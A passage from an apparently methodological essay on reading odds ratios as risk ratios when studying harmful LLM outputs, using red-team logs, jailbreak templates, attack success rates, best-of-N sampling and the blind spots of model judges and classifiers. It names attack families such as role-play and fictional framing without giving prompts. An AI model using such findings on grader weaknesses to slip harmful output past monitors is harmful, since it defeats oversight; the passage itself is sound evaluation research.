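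King and Zeng's wording of the rare event assumption excludes such a log. In the strict form, both risks tend to zero. In a second version, the outcome prevalence becomes arbitrarily small while the exposure distribution stays "bounded away from zero", which for a yes-or-no exposure means that each group's share of the population stays above some fixed positive number.

Without that clause, harm could become as rare as one likes while the OR stayed far from the RR. To see this, cut both the template's share of the log and the baseline risk tenfold at each step, and leave the template's own risk at 60%:

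| Template's share | Baseline risk | Overall harm | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.65% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.065% | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.0065% | 2.5 |

Overall harm can fall a hundredfold without changing the inflation factor only because the template's share of conversations can fall too. If that share stayed at 1%, template conversations would contribute 1% × p₁ to the overall rate, so an overall rate of 0.0065% would mean that at most 0.65% of them were harmful. As the overall rate approached zero, p₁ would too.

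King and Zeng also point out that if both risks tend to zero, as the assumption requires, so does the difference between them, however strong the real effect. They think this is implausible for most applications. The two risks in the log differ by almost 60 percentage points, and anyone with reason to expect a gap that large already has reason to doubt the assumption.

### Comparing the exposure with the harm

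A real log has one exposure prevalence, which doesn't shrink towards anything. What an analyst needs to know is how small P must be for a given e. Both terms of the weighted average are at least zero, so e × p₁ cannot exceed P, and therefore

p₁ ≤ P / e

Inflation stays under 10% if the exposed risk is below one eleventh, or 9.1%. This is guaranteed when the exposure is more than 11 times as common as harmful outputs (P < e/11). With a template in 1% of conversations, overall harm would have to be below 0.09% for this guarantee to hold. It is 0.65%, so the template is only about one and a half times as common as harmful outputs.

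Yada's main example passes this check. In an imaginary city, 30% of people have had contact with a chemical, and 3% of them develop a disease, compared with 1% of everyone else. Overall, 1.6% of people get the disease, so exposure is almost 19 times as common as disease. The RR is 3 and the OR is 3.06. Yada also simulates a version in which both risks are ten times as high. Exposure is then less than twice as common as disease, and the OR is 3.86.

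Passing the check is enough to show that the OR is close to the RR, but the two can also be close when the data fail it. Suppose the template in the invented log raised the risk only from 0.5% to 1%. Overall harm would be about 0.5%, half the template's share, so the log would fail the check badly, yet the RR would be 2 and the OR 2.01. The limit P/e is the risk the exposed group would have if it accounted for every harmful output. Here it accounts for only 2% of them, so the limit of 50% is far above the true risk of 1%. In the original log it accounts for 92%, and the limit of 65% is close to the true risk of 60%. An analyst whose data fail the check needs other evidence about the exposed group's risk, because the overall rate can't show whether that risk is low.

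The analyst may not know the exposure prevalence in the base population. If the controls are a fair sample of the non-harmful transcripts, their exposed share can stand in for it. A harmful exposure is always rarer among such controls than in the base population, because more of its transcripts became cases, so this substitution can only make the check stricter. In Yada's example the difference is trivial, with 29.6% of the controls exposed against 30% of the city. In the deployment log it is 0.4% against 1%. The check still needs a figure for P, which the sample can't supply. (With a good figure for e, the analyst can estimate the RR itself from the cases, which is Yada's main proposal.)

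### The same odds ratio and the same overall harm

Exposure prevalence affects the RR even when the OR and the overall rate of harm are both known. Suppose the OR is 6 and 10% of transcripts are harmful. The two risks then depend on how many transcripts have the exposure:

| Exposure prevalence | Baseline risk | Exposed risk | RR | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 39.2% | 4.0 | 1.49 |
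| 10% | 7.5% | 32.7% | 4.4 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 3.2% | 16.8% | 5.2 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 10.9% | 5.5 | 1.10 |

When almost nobody is exposed, the unexposed group is nearly the whole population, so its risk must be close to the overall 10%, and the exposed group's risk is well above that. When almost everybody is exposed, the exposed group's risk is close to 10% and the unexposed group's risk is lower. Both risks fall as the exposure becomes more common, which moves the OR closer to the RR.

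At 10% overall harm, an OR of 6 corresponds to an RR between 4.0 and 5.5, depending on how common the exposure is. Reading the OR as a risk ratio would therefore overstate the RR by 9% to 50%. The range widens as harm becomes more common. At the red team's 40%, an OR of 6 is compatible with any RR between 2 and 4. The red team's RR is 3 because it framed half of its conversations.

### When the unexposed group carries the risk

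An exposure can also be protective. Suppose a safety filter covers 95% of a product's traffic, and the other 5% reaches the model through an older route without the filter. Harmful outputs appear in 0.5% of the filtered conversations and 40% of the unfiltered ones, or about 2.5% of all conversations.

The filter cuts the risk 80-fold, from 40% to 0.5%, but it cuts the odds 133-fold. The check limits the risk only in the group whose share goes into it. For a protective exposure (OR below 1), the unexposed group has the higher risk, so the analyst should use that group's share. Here that share is 5%, only twice the rate of harm, so the data fail the check. The filtered group's share is 38 times the rate of harm, so an analyst who used it would wrongly conclude that the data pass.

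Swapping the exposed and unexposed labels makes this the same problem as the jailbreak template. If the exposure is "no filter", 5% of conversations are exposed, their risk is 40%, the RR is 80 and the OR is 133.

The two figures are nearly the same as percentage reductions, 98.75% for the risk and 99.25% for the odds. The difference matters more in a forecast of the remaining harm. If the product has a million conversations, the 950,000 filtered ones include 4,750 harmful outputs, but someone who divided the 40% baseline risk by the odds ratio of 133 would expect about 2,900.

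### Exposure prevalence in real traffic

Jailbreak techniques are common in red-team data because testers set out to use them. In the red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes, impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 dialogues, 51% of the total. This is close to the 50% in the invented red team, although the real attacks worked far less often. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for the least successful family of techniques to 17.2% for the most successful. Comparing those two families gives an RR of 1.83 and an OR of 2.00, so the OR is just over 9% higher. The OR is a tolerable substitute for the RR here because no family has a very high risk, even though harm is far more common in these data than in the deployment log.

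Jailbreaks are much rarer among ordinary users. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng (not King's co-author), Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. A search for typical jailbreak wording matched 0.43% of users' messages, or 0.35% after correction for false matches. Even if every matching message came from a different conversation, only 0.8% of conversations would contain one. The 1% in the invented log is therefore a little high, but of the right order of magnitude. Zeng, Hasan and He caution that their rates describe people trying out models and are not base rates for deployed products.

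The figure also depends on how broadly the analyst defines the exposure. At least one of the study's two detectors, which also looked for insults, threats and toxic content, flagged 6.82% of conversations. One well-known jailbreak template accounted for only 191 messages, or about one in 7,800. If that template were the exposure, harmful outputs would have to be rarer than one in 86,000 messages to pass the check. Narrow exposures are attractive to study because they point to a specific fix, but a low overall rate of harm is very weak evidence about the risk they carry.

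Exposure prevalence measured on one model also can't safely be assumed for another. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user's messages contained harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. Most of the variation appeared in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it came mainly from differences in who used each model and what they sent it.

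The published figures for production traffic are rates of flagged queries. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a classifier for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, while an earlier system had flagged 0.38%. Both figures include false alarms, which the newer system was designed to reduce, so neither is the rate of real attempts. If a flag from the newer classifier were the exposure, harmful outputs would have to occur in fewer than 4.5 per 100,000 queries to pass the check.

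Only some kinds of harm are rare enough to pass this check. If jailbreak wording were as common in ChatGPT as in the 2023 conversations, at 0.35% of messages, which is a rough guess, a category would need fewer than 32 harmful responses per 100,000 to pass. Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's production rates for nine categories of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts. Six are below 32, ranging from self-harm at 3.7 to violent wrongdoing at 15.9. For those six, an odds ratio for jailbreak wording would overstate the risk ratio by less than 10% even if jailbreaks accounted for every harmful response. Hate (39.0), harassment (63.4) and sexual content (110.2) would fail. An analyst should therefore run the check separately for each kind of harm. A pooled category of "any harmful output" will be the least likely to pass.

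Developers can estimate P from their own logs unless it is very low. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its method of replaying past conversations with a new model can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Harm that occurs in one in 200,000 messages would pass the check for any exposure found in more than about one in 18,000.

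Outsiders need a wider margin. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations with newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in production. The predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate 95% of the time. An auditor who estimates 5 harmful outputs per 100,000 this way should allow for about 55, so the exposure would have to appear in at least 0.6% of conversations to pass. Jailbreak wording might not be common enough, based on the 2023 figures.

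## Which transcripts serve as controls, and what counts as one event

The rare event assumption has mattered so far because all the controls have been harmless transcripts. An analyst can also draw controls from the whole base population, including harmful transcripts, or from whatever is still at risk each time a case occurs. The calculation is the same under all three schemes, but the result estimates a different quantity in each.

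### Controls from all transcripts

In the red-team data, the exposure odds are 3 among harmful conversations and 0.5 among harmless ones, so the OR is 3/0.5 = 6. Among all 10,000 conversations, the exposure odds are 5,000/5,000 = 1, so the RR is 3/1 = 3.

By Bayes' theorem, the exposure odds among harmful transcripts equal the RR multiplied by P(E)/P(U), the exposure odds among all transcripts. Controls drawn from all transcripts estimate P(E)/P(U), so dividing by their exposure odds leaves the RR, whether or not harm is rare.

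Suppose the analyst keeps the 400 cases and draws 500 controls from the full set. On average, 250 will be framed and 250 unframed. About 200 of the 500 will be harmful, and about 20 of those will already be among the cases. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012) admit in *Case–control studies: basic concepts* that this overlap looks strange, but point out that the denominator of any risk also includes the people who fall ill. If the analyst removed the 200 harmful controls, 100 framed and 200 unframed would remain, and the ratio would go back to 6.

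Some audits may already include controls of this kind. The 600 random conversations in the chatbot audit by Stamatis and colleagues could be used to estimate how common an exposure is in the whole log, if they were drawn from both flagged and unflagged conversations. But the audit's three failures are far too few to serve as cases.

### Controls drawn as each case occurs

The third scheme depends on time, so it suits accounts better than single transcripts. A case is an account's first harmful output. Whenever a case occurs, the analyst draws another account that is open and has not yet produced a harmful output, and looks up the exposure of both accounts on that date. The exposure odds ratio then estimates the rate ratio, which compares new cases per month at risk between exposed and unexposed accounts. Cummings notes that this design does not require the outcome to be rare.

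Pearce (2012), in *Classification of epidemiological study designs*, applies all three schemes to one imaginary cohort. Of 10,000 exposed people, 1,813 fall ill within ten years, compared with 952 of 10,000 unexposed people. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, repeats the exercise with a more common disease. The last row of the table is for the red team's conversations, treated as accounts whose risks of 60% and 20% built up at a constant rate.

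| Example | Risks | OR (controls without the event) | RR (controls from everyone at the start) | Rate ratio (controls at risk at each case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce 2012 | 18.1% and 9.5% | 2.11 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Pearce 2026 | 30% and 15% | 2.43 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Red team, as accounts | 60% and 20% | 6 | 3 | 4.1 |

The ratios differ because cases affect each denominator differently. The denominator of the odds is the number of non-cases, which falls with each new case. The denominator of the risk is everyone present at the start, so new cases don't change it. The denominator of the rate is time at risk, and each case removes only the time that the person would still have spent at risk. The exposed group has more cases, so its odds and rate denominators shrink more, and the rate ratio falls between the risk ratio and the odds ratio.

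Applied to chat data, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Controls in a log of transcripts | Controls in a set of accounts | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the event | Transcripts with no harmful output | Accounts with no harmful output by the end of the month | OR |
| Whole base population | All transcripts | All accounts at risk on the first day | RR |
| At risk at each case | Messages sent at about the same time as the harmful one | Accounts still at risk on the date of each case | Rate ratio |

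The last row is harder to apply to transcripts because a single response has no follow-up period. Vandenbroucke and Pearce describe a study of phone use and car accidents whose controls are other moments when people were driving. In a chat log, the equivalent control is a random message sent around the time of each harmful output, whatever the model replied. The ratio then compares harmful outputs per framed message with those per unframed message.

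Accounts also leave when developers ban them or users abandon them, and they can't become cases after that. Drawing controls from the first day's accounts doesn't adjust for these departures, so the resulting RR may be biased if many accounts leave and exposed accounts leave at a different rate from unexposed ones. Controls drawn when each case occurs come only from the accounts that remain.

Harmful items belong among the controls only if they could have become cases during the study. Greenland, Thomas and Morgenstern warned in 1986 that unrestricted inclusion of existing cases would not give an unbiased estimate of the RR "or anything else". The number of existing cases in a population depends on recovery, treatment and death as well as on how often people fall ill.

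Bans have the same effect for accounts. Suppose that 10,000 accounts have had no harmful output before November, that half of them use role play, and that 20% of the role-play accounts and 10% of the others have their first harmful output that month. The exposure odds are 2 among cases and 1 among the accounts at risk, so the ratio is 2, the true RR. Now add 1,000 accounts that had harmful outputs before November, 800 of which use role play. If the pool of controls includes them, the exposure odds among controls rise to 5,800/5,200 and the ratio falls to 1.8. If the developer had banned those accounts in October, the ratio would still be 2. The estimate would therefore vary with the developer's ban policy, even though the effect of role play had not changed.

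### What published case-control studies estimate

In medicine, most published studies avoid the first scheme. Knol and colleagues surveyed 150 case-control studies, taking 50 from each of three groups of journals (general medicine, epidemiology and clinical specialties) and working backwards from early 2007. Two reviewers independently classified how each study had chosen its cases and controls, and the team used a decision tree to work out what each study's odds ratio estimated.

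| Quantity the odds ratio estimated | Assumption needed | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | Stable exposure distribution | 57 |
| Rate ratio | None | 48 |
| Risk ratio | Rare disease | 16 |
| Risk ratio | Losses to follow-up unrelated to exposure | 1 |
| Prevalence odds ratio | None | 12 |
| Unclear | – | 16 |

The prevalence odds ratio compares people who already have a disease with people who don't, regardless of when they fell ill. A stable exposure distribution means the exposed share of the population stays the same while cases accumulate. Fifty-seven studies needed this assumption and 16 needed the disease to be rare, but none discussed the assumption it needed.

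Textbooks may be part of the reason. Of the 26 epidemiology textbooks that Knol's team consulted, eight mentioned no assumption for interpreting the odds ratio and another eight mentioned only the rare disease assumption. The team could not tell how often the assumptions failed in the surveyed articles, because the articles gave too little information to check.

Vandenbroucke and Pearce conclude from the survey that teachers should stop treating the rare disease assumption as central. That is good advice for medicine, where most researchers sample from dynamic populations, such as the residents of a city, which people keep entering and leaving. But an analyst who compares harmful transcripts with harmless ones from a finished red-team exercise has a fixed set and draws controls from those without the event, which puts the study in the row with 16 entries. This design still needs the assumption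 if the odds ratio is to be read as a risk ratio, and a reader who has learned that modern case-control studies don't need it could easily misapply that lesson here.

### When the exposure spreads during the study

Anyone who samples from live traffic also has to consider whether the exposure distribution is stable. Harmful transcripts are scarce, so collecting enough cases may take months, while controls are plentiful enough to draw in one afternoon from the latest logs.

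Suppose a prompt template has no effect on harm, but its share of traffic grows steadily from 10% to 50% over six months while total traffic stays constant. About 30% of the cases from the whole period then contain the template, so their exposure odds are 30/70, or 0.43. Controls drawn only from the last day have exposure odds of 50/50, or 1. The odds ratio is 0.43, so the template seems to cut harm by more than half.

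| When the analyst draws controls | Template's share of controls | Odds ratio with no true effect |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10% | 3.86 |
| Middle of the period | 30% | 1.00 |
| Last day | 50% | 0.43 |
| Evenly over the period | 30% | 1.00 |

These odds ratios would be the same, and still wrong, if only one output in a million were harmful. A larger sample would make them more precise without correcting them. The size of the error depends on how much the exposure changes, so it can easily exceed the inflation that comes from a common outcome.

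Vandenbroucke and Pearce give two remedies for when an exposure becomes more or less common during a study, as when a newer contraceptive pill gains market share during a study of blood clots. Researchers can draw all the controls from the middle of the period, which works if the exposure rises or falls in a roughly straight line. Or they can draw one or more controls each time a case occurs, which needs no assumption about the shape of the trend. They should then account for the matching on time in the analysis, or at least check whether it makes a difference.

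The use of jailbreak templates and model features probably doesn't often grow at a steady rate. If the template stayed at 10% of traffic for the first four fifths of the period and then jumped to 50%, it would appear in 18% of cases. It would appear in only 10% of controls drawn from the middle of the period, so the odds ratio would be 1.98, again with no true effect. When an exposure can become common suddenly, it is much safer to draw a control at the time of each case.

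When a developer replaces one model version with another for every user on the same day, a case and a control matched to the same hour always have the same version, so these pairs can't be used to compare the versions. To compare them, the analyst needs to know how many conversations took place before and after the change, or to find a period when both versions were in use.

Old collections of failures raise a similar problem. If researchers took cases from past misbehaviour, such as OpenAI's set of hard prompts, and controls from this month's traffic, they would be comparing two periods as well as two outcomes. A feature that had only become less common over time would then appear to increase the risk of harm.

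### Cyclists, crashes and attempts at misuse

Even with the right timing, an analyst has to decide whose transcripts make up the base population. Epidemiologists have argued about the same choice in studies of bicycle helmets.

Thompson and colleagues (1989), in *A case-control study of the effectiveness of bicycle safety helmets*, compared 235 cyclists who had sought emergency care for head injuries with 433 treated at the same five hospitals for other cycling injuries. The odds ratio for helmet use was 0.15, which they reported as an 85% reduction in the risk of head injury. Head injuries made up 35% of the two groups combined. If that was also the share among all treated cyclists, the risk without a helmet must have been above 35%, since helmets protect. By the inflation formula, the RR is then at least 0.21, a reduction of at most 79%. This calculation treats the odds ratio as if it came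 from a plain two-by-two table.

Hagel and Boivin argued that helmet studies don't need the rare disease assumption. According to *On the need for the rare disease assumption in some case-control studies* (Cummings and Koepsell, 2001), Hagel and Boivin imagined a study population of everyone riding a bicycle, with controls drawn at random from all riders, whether or not they had just crashed. Head injuries are very rare in that population, so the odds ratio is safe to read as a ratio of rates. But the hospital study's controls had all been hurt, so the study measures whether a helmet protects the head of someone who needs treatment after a cycling accident, and head injury is common among those people.

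Changing the population can affect more than how rare the outcome is. In *Bicycle helmet effectiveness is not overstated*, Olivier and Radun (2017) defended hospital controls against a critic who thought they exaggerate the benefit of helmets. They compared odds ratios based on hospital controls with risk ratios based on surveys of helmet use. For children in Seattle, the odds ratio was 0.34 and the risk ratio was 0.44. In Victoria, Australia, the odds ratio was 0.50 and the risk ratio was 0.35.

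The Victorian result would be impossible within one population, because an OR is always further from 1 than the RR. The two figures must therefore describe groups of cyclists that differ in more than how common head injury is. The Victorian risk ratio also depends heavily on an estimate that 25% of cyclists wore helmets. In surveys, the share ranged from 8% of adults riding for recreation in Melbourne to over 70% of children riding to school there. Olivier and Radun note that the two designs should give similar odds ratios if wearing a helmet is unrelated to the chance of crashing.

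For a language model, an attempt at misuse corresponds to the crash. Suppose a log of 1,000,000 conversations includes 5,000 in which the user is trying to get harmful output. Role play appears in 1,000 of these attempts and succeeds 60% of the time, while the other 4,000 succeed 20% of the time. The remaining 995,000 conversations are ordinary and never produce harm. Among the attempts, the RR is 3 and the OR is 6, as in the red-team data. Among all conversations, the answer depends on how often ordinary users role-play:

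| Ordinary conversations with role play | RR, all conversations | OR, all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.1 | 36.1 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Because only 0.14% of all conversations are harmful, the OR is close to the RR in every row. But the RR ranges from 35 to 0.5, even though role play triples an attempt's chance of success in every row. The RR equals 3 only in the middle row, where ordinary users role-play exactly as often as those attempting misuse. Olivier and Radun give the same condition for helmets and crashes. In the last row, which might describe an app for interactive fiction, role play seems to halve the risk.

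A team that wants to know where in its traffic to look for harmful outputs needs the ratio for all conversations. To find out whether the model is weaker against role play, it should compare role-play attempts with other attempts. Harm is common among attempts, so the OR approximates the RR poorly there. Drawing controls from all attempts, including successful ones, would give the RR of 3 directly.

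Attempts may be hard to tell from ordinary use, especially when they fail. Helmet researchers have the same problem with crashes, since most falls go unrecorded. Olivier and Radun found that 18% of injured cyclists without helmets had a serious head injury, but they treated this as an upper limit on the risk after a crash because the data leave out cyclists who fall and go home unhurt. At a baseline risk of 18%, an odds ratio of 0.31 corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.35. If the data included every fall, the baseline risk would be lower and the two ratios would be closer together.

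### One attempt or a hundred

Whether harm is rare also depends on the unit that the analyst counts. If each attempt has a chance p of producing harmful output, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful output in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose one method works 2% of the time and another 0.5% of the time:

| Attempts per account | Risk, first method | Risk, second method | RR | OR |
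|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 18% | 4.9% | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2.2 | 10 |
| 392 | 99.96% | 86% | 1.16 | 448 |

As the number of attempts grows, both risks approach 100%, so the RR falls towards 1 while the OR rises without limit. At 100 attempts, an analyst who used accounts with a harmful output as cases and accounts without one as controls would get an OR of 10, while one who sampled single attempts from the same logs would get 4.1. The rate ratio per attempt stays at about 4 however many attempts there are, and an analyst who drew controls from the accounts still at risk at each attempt would recover it.

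The 392 in the last row comes from a comparison examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). An earlier paper had reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. For its own method, the paper drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. It drew only one response per request for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that with 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The two ASRs therefore don't show which method is better, and neither would a risk ratio or an odds ratio calculated from them.

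They add that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, since published rates usually measure the share of goals achieved, counting each harmful request as one goal, and the number of attempts allowed per goal varies between papers. Definitions are often ambiguous, and the code released with a paper often omits the calculation.

The way a study scores its baseline can greatly change the result. Another paper that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss reported an ASR of 88% for its best jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the best of about 50 attempts. Its baseline was 31%, from a single response to each plain request. Those figures give an RR of 2.8 and an OR of 16. When Chouldechova's team sampled 50 responses to each plain request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Against that baseline, the RR is 1.06 and the OR is 1.5. The 1.5 is a rough figure because the two teams used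 different judges and Chouldechova's team chose sampling settings that made responses more varied. Still, it suggests that most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from allowing more tries.

Real attempts are seldom independent in the way the formula assumes. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance on each try, so 87% of requests succeed within 100 tries. It could also mean that 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the share stays at 2% after any number of tries. In the experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success of a single response stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries varied considerably and was higher under settings that gave more requests a small chance of success. An analyst therefore can't convert a rate per attempt into a rate per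 account without knowing how success varies between requests.

Users also differ in how often they try. Suppose that role play has no effect and every attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output, but accounts that use role play make 100 attempts each and other accounts make 10. Then 63% of the role-play accounts have at least one harmful output, compared with 9.6% of the others. The RR per account is 6.6 and the OR is 16. These ratios describe the accounts correctly and could help a team decide which accounts to review, but they don't measure how role play affects the model, because both are 1 when calculated per attempt.

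## When flagged transcripts are not the same as harmful ones

Every calculation so far has assumed that the analyst knows which transcripts are harmful. In a large log, the analyst usually knows only which ones a classifier or a model judge has flagged. Two numbers describe how well the flags match the harm. The sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. (Medical writers often give the specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

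A classifier acts as an extra stage of sampling. If it catches 80% of harmful transcripts in both the exposed and unexposed groups, flags nothing harmless, and the controls are all harmless, the 80% cancels out of the OR like any other sampling fraction. If any of those conditions fails, the OR can change.

### Flagging that depends on the exposure

Suppose the red team's classifier flags 90% of the harmful framed conversations but only 45% of the harmful unframed ones, and the analyst confirms by hand that every control is harmless. The classifier then flags 2,700 framed and 450 unframed harmful conversations, so the OR is 12 instead of 6. The earlier search that caught framed harm twice as often inflated the OR in the same way.

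The OR is too high by a factor of 90/45 = 2, the ratio of the two sensitivities. This factor doesn't depend on the risks, so assuming that harm is rare doesn't correct it. If harm were a thousand times rarer in both groups, the OR would still be double its true value. Drawing controls from all transcripts doesn't help either, since the result would be 6 when the true RR is 3.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the classifier caught 45% of the framed harm and 90% of the unframed harm, the OR would be 3, which would match the true RR only by coincidence.

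In *Implications of outcome misclassification in risk effect modeling in cancer population studies*, Hill, Albert and colleagues simulated groups of 50,000 people in which an exposure had a true odds ratio of 2.72 for cancer. When the records included 90% of cancers in exposed people and 75.7% in unexposed people, the estimates centred on about 3.22, and only 2% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When they swapped these percentages, the estimates centred on 2.17 and none of the intervals contained the true value.

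When the exposure is the target model, a judge whose error rates differ between models can make their attack success rates appear different when they are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% for one system, and 76% and 16% for the other. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, which give an RR of 1.3 and an OR of 1.8, although both should be 1. They note that an earlier study found its judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour in Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

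### Missed harm among the controls

Hand-checking every control is slow, so an analyst may draw controls from the unflagged transcripts. Some of these will be harmful transcripts that the classifier missed. Epidemiologists face the same problem with prostate cancer, because doctors usually don't take a biopsy from a man with a low blood test result. *Misclassification of outcome in case-control studies* (Gilbert, Martin and colleagues, 2016) cites a finding that 15% of men with results below the usual threshold had the disease.

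Suppose the red team's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% in both groups and no false positives. It misses 600 harmful framed conversations and 200 harmful unframed ones, so 800 of the 6,800 unflagged conversations, or about 12%, are harmful. The unflagged pool has 2,600 framed and 4,200 unframed conversations, so its exposure odds are 0.62 instead of the 0.5 for harmless conversations alone. The flagged cases still have exposure odds of 3, so the OR falls from 6 to about 4.8.

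| Sensitivity in both groups | Harmful share of unflagged pool | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 80% | 12% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 25% | 3.9 |
| 4% | 39% | 3.05 |

As the classifier misses more harmful transcripts, the OR approaches the RR of 3. When it misses nearly all of them, the unflagged pool is almost the whole base population, and controls drawn from all transcripts give the RR. The values in between estimate neither the true OR nor the RR, and an analyst who doesn't know the classifier's sensitivity can't tell where in the table a result belongs.

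The table's figures also depend on flagging being equally sensitive in the two groups. If it catches 45% of framed harm and 90% of unframed harm, controls from the unflagged pool give an OR of 1.7, well below the RR. If those sensitivities are reversed, the OR is 11.9, so the harmful transcripts among the controls do almost nothing to offset the error among the cases.

When harm is rare in both groups, contamination barely changes the OR. If the red team's risks were 0.6% and 0.2%, a sensitivity of 80% would move the OR from 3.012 to 3.010. But a low overall rate of harm does not guarantee such a small change. In the log with the jailbreak template, 0.65% of conversations are harmful, and a classifier that misses a fifth of them leaves only about one harmful conversation in 770 unflagged ones. Nearly all the missed conversations use the template, while few harmless ones do. The missed conversations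 therefore raise the number of template conversations in the unflagged pool from 4,000 to 5,200, which lowers the OR from about 3,000 to 2,300.

### False positives among the cases

False positives put harmless transcripts among the cases. If the classifier flags harmless transcripts at the same rate with and without the exposure, these false cases have the same exposure odds as the controls and pull the odds ratio towards 1.

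False positives distort the odds ratio (OR) more when harmful conversations are rarer. In an invented log of 1,000,000 everyday conversations, half have a role-play framing, and 0.3% of the framed conversations and 0.1% of the others are harmful. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% catches 1,200 harmful framed conversations and 400 harmful unframed ones. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 2,500 harmless conversations from each group. About three quarters of the flagged conversations are then harmless, and the OR is 1.28 for being flagged, compared with 3.01 for being harmful.

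| False positive rate | Harmful share of flags, everyday log | OR, everyday log | Harmful share of flags, red team | OR, red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.01 | 100% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 62% | 1.89 | 99.8% | 5.98 |
| 0.5% | 24% | 1.28 | 99.1% | 5.88 |
| 1% | 14% | 1.15 | 98.2% | 5.76 |

(Both ORs use controls that the analyst has confirmed to be harmless.)

The logs in which an odds ratio is safest to read as a risk ratio are also the ones in which false positives distort the results most. In the everyday log, the two ratios agree, but a false positive rate of just 0.1% removes more than half of the apparent increase in risk. A rate of 1% hardly matters in the red team's data, but there the odds ratio is twice the risk ratio.

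Hill and colleagues found the same imbalance when errors did not depend on the exposure. When 1.95% of people had cancer, a false positive rate of only 0.5% lowered the estimated odds ratio from 2.72 to about 2.2. Missing a fifth of the cancers, with no false positives, lowered it by less than 1%. They conclude that researchers should focus on confirming the cases they have found. This is practical for transcripts too, because there are far fewer flagged ones to read than unflagged ones.

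A classifier that flags harmless fiction as harmful would instead push the OR up. If the false positive rate in the everyday log were 1% for framed conversations and 0.1% for the others, the OR would be 6.9.

### Eight graders on the same responses

Even the claim that harm is rare depends on who grades the responses. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, combined 100 harmful requests with nine published families of attack and gave the resulting 900 prompts to two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Eight language models from five organisations then used the same rubric to grade every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. All eight graded the same responses, so any difference in the results came from the graders.

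For Qwen's responses, the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the grader to 24.8% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a 25-fold difference. For Gemma's, Llama 3.1 8B labelled no responses as compliant, and the rates from the other seven graders ranged from 0.9% to 19.9%, a 22-fold difference. Most of the gap came from three small graders, which labelled compliant answers as evasive. Without them, the rates still differed by a factor of 2.0 for Qwen and 2.7 for Gemma.

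Harm would count as rare by any of the usual cut-offs if the overall rate were 1.0%, but not if it were 24.8%. If an exposure present in half the responses tripled the risk, the inflation factor (the odds ratio divided by the risk ratio) would be 1.01 at an overall rate of 1.0% and 1.39 at 24.8%.

The higher rates are probably closer to the truth. Human annotators labeled about 100 responses from each model, and weighting those labels to represent all 900 gave compliance rates of 27% and 28%. A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare unless someone has measured the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer transaction agents, makes the same point about a judge that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

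High agreement between graders doesn't show that they can identify harmful responses, because refusals are common and easy to recognise. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of Gemma's responses, but it labelled none of the 128 responses that Gemini labelled compliant as compliant.

The graders' misses also depended heavily on the type of attack. This table counts the Qwen responses that the reference grader called compliant and shows how many of them three other graders also called compliant:

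| Attack family | Reference grader | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | 26 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Persona assignment | 29 | 8 | 14 | 29 |
| Temporal displacement | 45 | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Demonstration priming | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

If the reference grader were right, Llama 3.3 70B would have a sensitivity of 8% for fictional framing and 89% for temporal displacement. If Llama 3.3 70B chose the cases, the odds ratio for fictional framing relative to temporal displacement would be too low by a factor of nearly twelve. Llama 3.3 70B is not one of the three small graders, and it agreed with the reference grader on 81% of Qwen's responses.

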